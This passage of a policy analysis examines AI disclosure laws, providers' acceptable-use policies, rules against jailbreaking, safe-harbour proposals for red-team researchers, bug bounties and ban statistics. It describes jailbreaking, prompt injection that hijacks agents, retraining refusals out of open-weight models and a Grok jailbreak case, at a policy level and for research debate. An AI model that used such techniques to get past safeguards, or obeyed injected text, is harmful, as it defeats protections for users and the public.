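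These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 4, released in April 2025, is one of them. The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model and, in serious cases, have it withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

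### When a chatbot must identify itself

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. OpenAI had almost the same rule but dropped it in October 2025. A European shop with an unlabelled chatbot built on an OpenAI model may therefore comply with OpenAI's policies and still break the law.

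Article 50 also requires companies to label deepfakes and to tell people when a system is inferring their emotions. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Wilson Sonsini notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks.

California has several narrower laws. Since 2019 it has barred companies from using a bot that hides its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. Since 2025, clinics that use AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. And since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots have had to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

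California's clinic rule and Anthropic's policy both treat review by a professional as a safeguard. Anthropic requires disclosure as well as review, while California lets a clinic skip the disclosure if a nurse or doctor has checked the message. None of these laws would require a clinic to tell patients how often its app misses appendicitis.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release such a model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the report must include the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. A developer can put this information in the model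 card it already publishes.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public report with the EU's system of disclosure to regulators. But the term "generally applicable" excludes terms that a provider negotiates with a single customer, so OpenAI can publish its ban on a use without mentioning the partners it has exempted, and Anthropic doesn't have to reveal its government contracts.

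New York and Illinois have adopted much of California's law, with shorter deadlines for reporting incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Restrictions on use | Publish with each new frontier model | Same | Same |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish and follow | Same | Same, from 1 January 2028 |
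| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Large developers, those with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. In New York and Illinois, they must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts, or pay $1,000 a day.

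Lawyers disagree about the New York fines. The table follows Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the cap at $1 million per violation. California's penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish its restrictions, but that clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

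The federal government may also challenge the state laws. President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

### Catastrophes and everyday misuse

All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

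Providers do not have to report most violations of their acceptable-use policies. Suppose a gang uses a model to write phishing emails and steals from ten thousand pensioners. The provider does not have to report this, because people directed the crime and the losses are far below $1 billion. Nor does it have to report a symptom checker that sends patients with appendicitis home, even if the same fault harms hundreds of them in different clinics over several years.

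The list of restrictions in the transparency report is an exception, because it covers gambling and plagiarism as well as nerve gas. But the developer has to publish only the rules, not how often people break them.

Anthropic's documents reflect this division. According to its *Transparency Hub*, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and the Usage Policy is a separate document. When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, auditors will check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but they won't have to check whether it closes scammers' accounts.

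Disclosure law can reasonably start with catastrophes, because they could hurt people who never agreed to a provider's terms, and because fraud and medical negligence are already illegal. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most other state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. But those laws mostly regulate the businesses that use AI, and those businesses may know little about how the provider tested the model.

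### European bans in worldwide policies

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and providers have put several of these bans into their own policies. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists eight prohibited practices that customers must not use the company's services for. These include social scoring, inferring emotions at work or in schools, and using biometric data to work out someone's religion or sexuality.

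OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, which applied worldwide, also included versions of these bans. An employer in Texas who used an OpenAI model to judge from video whether staff looked bored would have broken OpenAI's rules, even though European law didn't apply.

Providers' policies often leave out the law's limits and exceptions. For example, the EU bans a social score only if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or takes place in an unrelated context. Under that rule, a library may score borrowers by how late they return books and limit their loans accordingly. OpenAI's 2025 wording covered classifying people by their social behaviour without either condition, so, read literally, it could have included the library.

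European police may use live facial recognition in public places to search for a kidnapped child, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. OpenAI's 2025 policies banned real-time biometric identification for law enforcement in public spaces and mentioned no exceptions, although the company's help page lists the law's exceptions.

Anthropic has borrowed from the Act too. Its 2024 policy forbade using biometric data to infer the same personal traits that Article 5 lists, including race, religion and trade union membership. An American company would be unlikely to include trade union membership by coincidence. The evidence of borrowing is weaker for social scoring, which Anthropic banned in 2023, before the Act became law. The Commission had proposed a ban in 2021, so Anthropic may have been anticipating the law or simply shared the concern.

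After the scandal over Grok's sexualised pictures, the EU added two bans on AI systems, covering those that generate child sexual abuse material and those that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not put a system on the market for either purpose, or release one without adequate safeguards if it foreseeably produces such material. OpenAI's help page doesn't list the new bans, but its usage policies already forbid both kinds of content.

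These bans give acceptable-use policies a new legal role. In the explanatory text of the amending law, the Council of the EU (2026) lists "usage restrictions" as a possible safeguard, along with refusal training, filters and abuse detection. A policy clause could therefore help a provider show that it took precautions. The clause would hardly be enough by itself, because the safeguards must demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, and many abusers ignore the terms.

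### What 500 model cards leave out

Many open-weight models fall outside most of these disclosure laws. In the EU they may qualify for the open-source exemption, and Chae and colleagues write that most are too small for California's law to cover. People who download such a model have to rely on its model card and licence.

Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable-use policy. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card contained, so the more popular models weren't noticeably better documented.

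Including Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, would raise the 21.2% to about 40%. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it. The researchers were right to leave these models out, since a developer could easily download Qwen from Hugging Face and never learn that the policy exists.

Their figures on safety content are less reliable because they come from keyword searches. The researchers report that 256 cards contained terms related to CBRN dangers, but their search terms included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's translation capabilities would count. The real number is probably much lower, which would strengthen their argument that the cards contain too little about safety.

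They also found that many warnings were too general to use. A card may warn that the model can generate harmful content but omit what the developer tested or which attacks succeeded. Few cards disclose in a standard way whether the developer trained the model on another model's outputs, though such training can pass on the other model's habits and blind spots.

Chae and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is a "safety card" on which developers record where a model came from, who or what judged its answers during training, how it responds to misuse, and what they didn't test. For example, they would report the share of harmful requests the model refused and how it behaved when users disguised those requests as role-play. The second is a standard template for acceptable-use policies. The third is a revised Apache licence with the policy attached, so that anyone who accepts the licence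 also accepts the restrictions.

The safety card is the most promising of the three because a developer can adopt it without changing the licence. The new licence would be harder to get adopted. It would not be open source in the established sense, and Google, DeepSeek and Meta have all recently released models under licences without use restrictions. A company that has just dropped its restrictions has little reason to restore them just because researchers offer a better template.

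Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that long forms seldom help the people who receive them. Chae and colleagues respond that developers are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers. That is true of a software company but less so of a small clinic. The template from Chae and colleagues itself runs to several pages of tables and checkboxes, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether better documentation reduces misuse.

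### Where risk information should start

One view is that contracts can handle most of this disclosure, because the deployer knows how people will use the product. A model's developer can't know, for instance, that a clinic treats mostly elderly patients. If a provider tried to warn every customer about every known fault, few of them could use the resulting document. Contracts can also pass on legally required information. In *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Thompson Coburn expects disclosures and use restrictions to become standard in business agreements for AI.

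A deployer usually can't find out what went into a model's training, or which faults the provider found and failed to fix. This supports the opposing view, that information about risks must start with the provider. Its proponents reason that only the provider has tested the model thoroughly, which is slightly overstated, since outside organisations test some models too. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the British and American government institutes and with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anyone with enough computing power can also test an open-weight model.

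Suppose a provider's tests show that its model underestimates abdominal pain in patients over 70. If the clinic knows this, it can test the app on older patients before launch and have a nurse check their cases. Otherwise it may learn of the problem only after someone is hurt. A clause like Meta's, which makes deployers disclose known dangers, wouldn't protect the first patients, because the clinic wouldn't know of the danger.

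The provider should therefore have to disclose faults in the model, and the deployer should test the finished product and warn its users. The EU comes closest to this arrangement. Its regulators can ask for a provider's evaluation results, but Annex XII doesn't include them in the minimum that companies building on the model must receive. Those companies are entitled to a "good understanding" of the model's limitations, but the provider can protect its trade secrets and has considerable room to decide how much detail that requires.

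The Commission can amend the annex as the technology develops. It could add a short list of the most important known faults in areas such as medicine, credit and hiring, where deployers are most likely to need it.

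## Rules against circumventing safeguards, and the researchers they catch

Outside researchers find many of the faults that AI providers miss in their own models, often by trying to get a model to break its own rules, known as jailbreaking. Criminals also jailbreak models, for malicious reasons. All five providers restrict jailbreaking in their acceptable-use policies, and three of them expect testers to get permission first.

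| Provider | What it forbids | Who may do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Circumventing our safeguards"; "unsolicited safety testing" | Testers it has invited; partners with an approved exception |
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking | Anyone with prior authorisation |
| SpaceXSI | Circumventing safeguards; jailbreaking; "adversarial prompting" | Its official red team; anyone with its written consent |
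| Google | Content that facilitates getting round safety filters | Possibly scientists, under its general exceptions |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures; enabling functions that Meta disabled | Nobody named in the policy |

A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

### Testing without tricks

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether chatbots give teenagers dangerous dieting advice. The student writes as a 15-year-old might and asks plain questions, without trying to trick the model.

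The student hasn't circumvented anything, but this is still a safety test that OpenAI didn't ask for. OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited", and the policy's section on training other models allows "model evaluation and benchmarking". Given where it appears, that permission probably means only that evaluation doesn't break the training rules. A benchmark of arithmetic is clearly fine, but a benchmark of how often a model refuses harmful requests could fall under either clause. OpenAI already had the ban on unsolicited safety testing in the autumn of 2025, so it isn't a recent mistake.

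Anthropic counts "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as a way of bypassing its guardrails, so whether the student breaks this rule depends on whether a plain question counts as an instruction. The student may also break the rule against requesting methods of restricting food, which has no exception for research. Anthropic exempts authorised security research only from its rules on attacking computers and on surveillance. It also forbids people to use Claude to bypass the guardrails of "other platforms or services". Read literally, this stops a researcher from having Claude write difficult test questions for a rival company's chatbot, even if that company has agreed to the test.

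SpaceXSI addresses circumvention in two places. One mentions red teams and written consent, while the other bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outright. SpaceXSI presumably means its consent to cover both, but "adversarial prompting" could include any question designed to expose a fault, so the student would be wise to ask.

Google's clause covers "generating or distributing content", which fits publishing a working jailbreak better than testing one. But on its help page, Google lists attempts to circumvent safety protections among the signs of misuse it looks for. The student's plain questions probably don't count as such attempts. If they do, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the student's whole Google account, including email.

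### Meta's clause, and models that users can retrain

Meta added its clause against circumventing safeguards in 2024. The clause isn't in the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released that April, but it is in the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, which came out in September. Llama 4's policy keeps the same wording.

The policy for Chameleon, a text and image model that Meta released in June 2024, has nearly the same clause. Chameleon may be the reason for the odd phrase about enabling "functionality disabled by Meta". The model could originally generate images, but Meta disabled that ability before releasing the weights. Within weeks, researchers in Shanghai published a retrained version that could generate images again.

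Often the main safeguard in a downloaded model is its trained tendency to refuse, and users can train that away without Meta knowing. So in practice the clause mostly affects people who publish what they have done, such as a developer who advertises an "uncensored" Llama on Hugging Face.

Meta allows developers to retrain Llama, and retraining for a harmless task can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The word "intentionally" exempts developers in that case, though the Chameleon clause lacks it. A publisher of crime novels who retrains Llama to write violent scenes it would otherwise refuse isn't exempt, because the publisher has removed a safety measure on purpose and the clause has no exception for lawful reasons.

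It also doesn't protect a researcher who removes the refusals from a private copy to find out how dangerous the model is without them. This is one of the most useful tests of an open-weight model, because attackers will remove the refusals too. Meta could easily exempt this kind of testing. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* has a similar ban, which also covers models that developers derive from Google's.

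### Evading bans and training rival models

Two related rules stop people from getting back in after a ban and from copying a model through its answers.

Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's. It also forbids anyone from giving access to a "person or entity" it has banned. If Anthropic mistakenly bans a university laboratory, a colleague who lends the laboratory an account also breaks the rules. OpenAI's usage policies have no separate clause on this, but returning after a ban surely counts as circumventing its safeguards. In guidance on GPT-5, OpenAI told developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts in their products, and warned that repeated violations could lead to the whole organisation losing access.

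OpenAI's ban on training other models is narrower than Anthropic's because it covers only models that compete with its own. In November 2026 OpenAI gave this rule its own section and listed the kinds of help it forbids. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to write training data or tasks for a competing model, to score or rank that model's answers during training, or to choose which examples it learns from. They also may not try to extract "protected reasoning", which seems to mean the reasoning that a model does before it answers and that OpenAI keeps hidden.

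The section applies even to people who never train a model. If a data-labelling company uses GPT to rank a client's chatbot answers, and the client trains a competitor to ChatGPT on the rankings, the labelling company has broken the rule.

Researchers may be caught by these rules when they share their data. OpenAI permits evaluation, but its restrictions also apply to anyone who later uses the outputs to train a rival or supplies them for that purpose. If the doctoral student publishes 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers so that others can check the results, and a competitor trains on them, the competitor has misused the data, but it is unclear whether the student has "supplied" it. OpenAI could settle this by exempting data that researchers publish for verification.

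Meta, by contrast, has allowed people to train other models on Llama's outputs since July 2024, when it dropped an explicit ban, as the blog post *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) points out. It made this change and added a rule against circumvention within about six months.

### The providers' case for asking first

Attackers have good reason to pose as researchers. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested live models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without notifying the companies before publication, and found that an academic pretext was among those that worked. If a provider exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would make that claim too. Requiring researchers to get permission first lets the provider check who they are, agree on limits and tell its monitoring staff what to expect.

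A successful test also produces the content that the safeguard is meant to prevent. A biologist who gets a model to give detailed instructions for a pathogen now has those instructions, and a careless paper could spread them. A sexual image of a real person can hurt that person even if a researcher made it.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports a case that supports both the rules and the researchers. The security firm Mindgard got Grok to make such images that July. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, suspected that further testing would produce material "that will trigger police at your door", which is a good reason to control who runs such tests. But if Mindgard could get these images, so could other people, and the public learned of the fault from an outside firm. SpaceXSI didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried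 the prompt, though Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

The researchers argue that companies shouldn't decide who may look for their mistakes. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes this case most fully. Its 23 authors, including Klyman, knew of researchers whose OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney accounts had been suspended during public-interest work.

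The paper details only one case, to protect the anonymity of the others. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning, explanation or refund, and replacing them soon cost hundreds of dollars.

Longpre and colleagues also describe subtler effects. Some researchers study milder problems than they would like, or share their results only with friends, because they don't know what a company will tolerate. People with contacts inside a company seem to get access more easily. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. As they acknowledge, this evidence leaves out researchers whom the rules deterred altogether, and those researchers' accounts would be the most useful.

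Losing an account is the more likely penalty, but researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and copyright law forbids breaking certain digital locks. The nearest example that Longpre and colleagues cite from generative AI comes from a copyright case rather than safety research. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

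Researchers asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would waive the parts of its usage policy that forbade the research, and it could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts. It could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or restore accounts after a transparent appeal.

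In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also remain subject to criminal law.

In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the argument to the American government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress encouraged protections for computer security research but not for AI safety research.

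### What providers have adopted since

OpenAI responded first. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its existing safe harbour for security research to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In its 2024 bounty terms, OpenAI promised this protection for research on "model issues" that followed its policy. The later ban on unsolicited safety testing seems to contradict that promise.

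Few others followed. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

The strongest promise so far comes from Europe. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. This includes versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" over the tests or the published findings, if the evaluators meet five conditions. Evaluators must not:

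- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's procedure for reporting flaws

That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than most researchers get, but the company selects the evaluators from those who apply, using criteria it must publish. The chapter also deals only with "systemic" risks such as biological weapons. The doctoral student, who never applied and is studying diets, probably isn't covered.

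HackerOne runs other companies' bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In January it launched a standard AI safe harbour that any of its clients can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, warns that this doesn't necessarily cover all research on AI.

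HackerOne advises companies not to decide by themselves whether someone acted in good faith. Anthropic runs its public bounty on HackerOne but reserves that decision for itself. In the May 2026 terms, it promises not to sue researchers who make a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues had objected to almost the same wording two years earlier. Anthropic does say it will generally presume good faith if people follow its guidelines.

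### The authorised routes and their limits

Researchers who want permission have several ways to get it, but most of them cover only a narrow range of faults.

| Route | Who can join | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Jailbreaks that reveal details about biological threats | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's public bounty | Anyone who follows the terms | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Excludes jailbreaks and harmful content |
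| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Applicants | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, weak account controls | Excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's red-team network | Selected experts | Tests that OpenAI commissions | OpenAI decides who tests what |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions. The maximum in 2024 was $15,000. Participants get free access to a version of the latest model, but they may not publish any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense until a flaw is fixed, but after that it mostly protects the company, and an academic who has to publish could reasonably turn the money down.

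In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. For example, website text that takes control of a user's agent qualifies if it works at least half the time. OpenAI will also pay for ways of evading account bans or exposing a model's hidden reasoning, both of which its usage policies otherwise forbid. Jailbreaks are out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI may still reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and can be fixed, so the student's findings on dieting might qualify.

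Google, Meta and SpaceXSI offer less to people who study harmful answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks and Meta's covers only privacy and security. xAI asked people to email jailbreaks to its safety team, separately from its bounty.

Anthropic has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks, but this doesn't give anyone permission to look for them. Someone who found one without authorisation would be admitting a violation by submitting the form. Joining Anthropic's verification programmes for biology or cybersecurity doesn't authorise people to attack the remaining safeguards either.

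Many researchers don't know where to report a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts, and found that researchers were often unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels in particular. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who tested without permission. The team built a form that can send one report to several companies at once, since the same flaw often affects several models.

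Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Creating or possessing such images can be a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who tests whether a model will produce them may commit a crime if it does. AI companies can't exempt researchers from these laws. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let approved organisations run these tests. Other governments would have to make similar exceptions for the tests to be legal in their countries.

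### Research that isn't looking for flaws

Bounties don't help researchers who use a model as a tool for studying something other than the model. Davidson and colleagues found several kinds of security and social science research that providers' terms seemed to forbid.

Davidson and colleagues feared that OpenAI's ban on national-security and intelligence work without its approval would affect any project with military funding, and noted that OpenAI provided no link for requesting approval. OpenAI has since explained how it judges such requests. Davidson and colleagues also thought that OpenAI's ban on predicting crime would stop studies of how online posts signal real-world violence. That reading is probably too strict, because OpenAI bans only predictions based "solely" on personal traits or profiling, and a threat that someone has posted is neither.

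Their worry about social science is better founded. OpenAI forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which many psychologists do in their work. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It now also exempts "aggregated or anonymized analysis", so a sociologist may use Claude to track the mood of a million anonymous posts. It is less clear whether a psychologist may use Claude to measure whether 50 named volunteers grow lonelier over a year. The volunteers' consent may help, since Anthropic also exempts analysis that people have agreed to.

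Experiments that involve deception are even harder to fit within the rules. In a Turing test, volunteers chat with either a person or a machine and guess which. The machine has to pose as human, which Anthropic forbids. The volunteers know they may be talking to a machine, and the experimenter tells them the truth afterwards, but the rule makes no exception for prior notice or debriefing.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight, as academic licences for software and data already do. This would suit the psychologist better than a safe harbour, which is for people who find flaws. Providers could rely on university ethics committees, which already review experiments on people, instead of judging each study themselves. Independent researchers would need another body to approve their work.

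### Would a safe harbour increase misuse?

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection would depend on what people had actually done. Someone who used a jailbreak to defraud pensioners could not gain protection by later claiming to have been testing the model.

This argument is convincing when applied to lawsuits. The threat of a breach-of-contract claim is more likely to deter a researcher with an employer and a cautious university lawyer than a fraudster using a false name and a stolen card. A promise not to sue should therefore bring in more reports without encouraging many criminals.

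Protecting researchers' accounts from closure is riskier, because an attacker posing as a researcher could do a lot of damage while a panel considered whether the research was genuine. The provider could instead suspend the account at once and restore it if the appeal succeeded. Approval through universities would also reduce the risk, because the provider could trace each request to an institution responsible for it. But that would exclude people like Southen, who found his evidence without a university's backing.

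More reports could also lead to some misuse. A software company can often fix a bug for good, but a jailbreak may keep working in a slightly different form after the provider has blocked the original. Publishing it could then help attackers even after the agreed delay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends requiring researchers to disclose flaws responsibly and obey the law, and giving nobody blanket immunity. Companies could offer these terms by contract without waiting for legislation.

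A provider could measure the risk by first allowing tests without permission on subjects where a successful test does little damage, such as dieting advice or racial bias, while still requiring permission for work on biological weapons. After a year it could publish how many new flaws people had reported, how many of those claiming protection were malicious, and how often others had exploited a flaw after its publication. Providers may already have some of this evidence in their records of appeals. If most people who appeal a jailbreaking ban as researchers are genuine, the present rules mainly stop useful work, but if most are impostors, requiring permission is justified even though some flaws go unreported.

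## Whether the rules are enforced

How far a provider can enforce its acceptable-use policy depends first on where the model runs, and then on how hard the company tries. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but Meta has no accounts to ban when people download Llama and run it on their own computers.

### From a flagged request to a ban

According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan Gemini API traffic for violations of the prohibited use policy, and employees may then review a project that keeps looking suspicious. The scans would cover, for example, a fraudster who buys API access and has Gemini write text messages that pretend to come from a bank.

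OpenAI says it uses several kinds of software to enforce its rules. Classifiers estimate whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, and reasoning models can assess longer exchanges.

Software can't enforce these rules alone, because violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations break the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 950 violations and about 10,000 conversations that break no rules. If the provider banned everyone flagged, more than nine in ten bans would be wrong.

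Reviewers need records to sort these cases. Google keeps prompts, any added context and the model's answers for 55 days to detect violations, and doesn't train models on these logs. Reviewers can use them to see whether a fraudster sent one odd message or five hundred. Keeping logs longer would expose more of what honest customers write, but if someone spreads a scheme over six months, the early logs may be deleted before anyone reviews them. When a cloud company resells a model, as Amazon does with Claude, the model's developer may have no logs.

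OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation or find a violation.

The penalties vary in severity. Google may first email the customer to ask about the project and suggest changes. It can then limit or suspend access and, as a last resort, close the customer's access to the API and other Google services. Anthropic can warn users, slow their access, suspend them or ban them. OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it finds an offence that merits a ban, and may also close the user's other accounts and watch for new ones.

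According to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, Anthropic counts violations across a business's whole API account. A travel company with a million customers could therefore receive a warning because a few hundred of them commit fraud, which gives it a reason to watch for abuse in its own product.

All three providers allow appeals. Google includes an appeal link in its notice. Users banned by Anthropic can log in to reach an appeal form, delete their accounts and export their data, though Anthropic may restrict exports after some violations. Anthropic warns that replies to appeals are taking longer than usual and promises no deadline, which is a serious problem for a business whose product has stopped working.

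Enforcement also fails when a safeguard is left off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic had presented these classifiers as a central protection when it launched Claude Opus 4. An outsider could not have discovered the gap by reading Anthropic's policy.

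### Why downloaded models escape

Almost none of these enforcement methods work once people have downloaded a model's weights. If a fraudster runs Llama on a rented server, Meta has no prompts to scan and no logs to review. It can end the fraudster's licence, but only after somebody else reports the fraud and Meta finds out who is responsible. It can't check whether the fraudster then deletes the model.

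The remedy is more useful against a company that operates openly and has customers to lose. Cloud companies that host Llama for others can also monitor their own servers and close accounts, so some use of open-weight models can be observed.

Daniel McDuff and colleagues studied licences with use restrictions in 2024, when about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them. They argued for standard clauses that developers could adapt to fields such as medicine, and for tools to support the licences, including some to track whether people follow them. Tracking could work reasonably well for what people publish. Software could search a site such as Hugging Face for adapted models whose developers had dropped the original restrictions, or for models advertised for a forbidden purpose. It couldn't detect someone using a private copy to write scam messages unless the developer had built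 in some form of reporting, and a user who controls the weights and code could remove that.

### What companies disclose about enforcement

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they publish each of 100 pieces of information. Five of these concern acceptable-use policies: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the policy, how often it does so, and how the rules differ between regions.

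Every company got the two points for stating who may use its model and for what. Those points make up 40% of the score, so any difference between companies' scores comes from enforcement and regional rules.

| Score on acceptable use | Companies | What the score implies about enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic | Discloses both its process and its statistics |
| 80% | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | Discloses at least one of the two |
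| 60% | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Discloses one at most |
| 40% | Meta | Discloses neither |

The average was 69%, far above the average of about 41 out of 100 for the whole index. Companies are thus more open about their rules than about, for example, their training data. But listing bans takes little effort, and Meta's score shows that a company can do it without disclosing anything about what happens to people who ignore them.

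The index measures disclosure, so a company that bans hardly anyone could still score 100% by disclosing that. The scores also date from 2025, and OpenAI has since described its process in more detail. Wan and colleagues dropped earlier questions about whether companies justify their decisions and allow appeals, and added the question about how often companies enforce their rules. Public statistics are useful to researchers, but a user who has lost an account would probably prefer an explanation of the decision.

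### What the ban figures show

Anthropic publishes a count every six months. The table combines its figures for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) with those it released in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
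| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or it may have become more willing to admit mistakes, and the totals are consistent with either. Readers also can't use the totals to work out how many people broke the acceptable-use policy, because Anthropic now includes bans for breaking its terms of service and for using Claude from an unsupported country, and because one spammer can have thousands of accounts closed.

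About 3.5% of bans in the latest period led to an appeal. Many of the other accounts were probably fake, but some may have belonged to people who gave up. Anthropic could estimate how many by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

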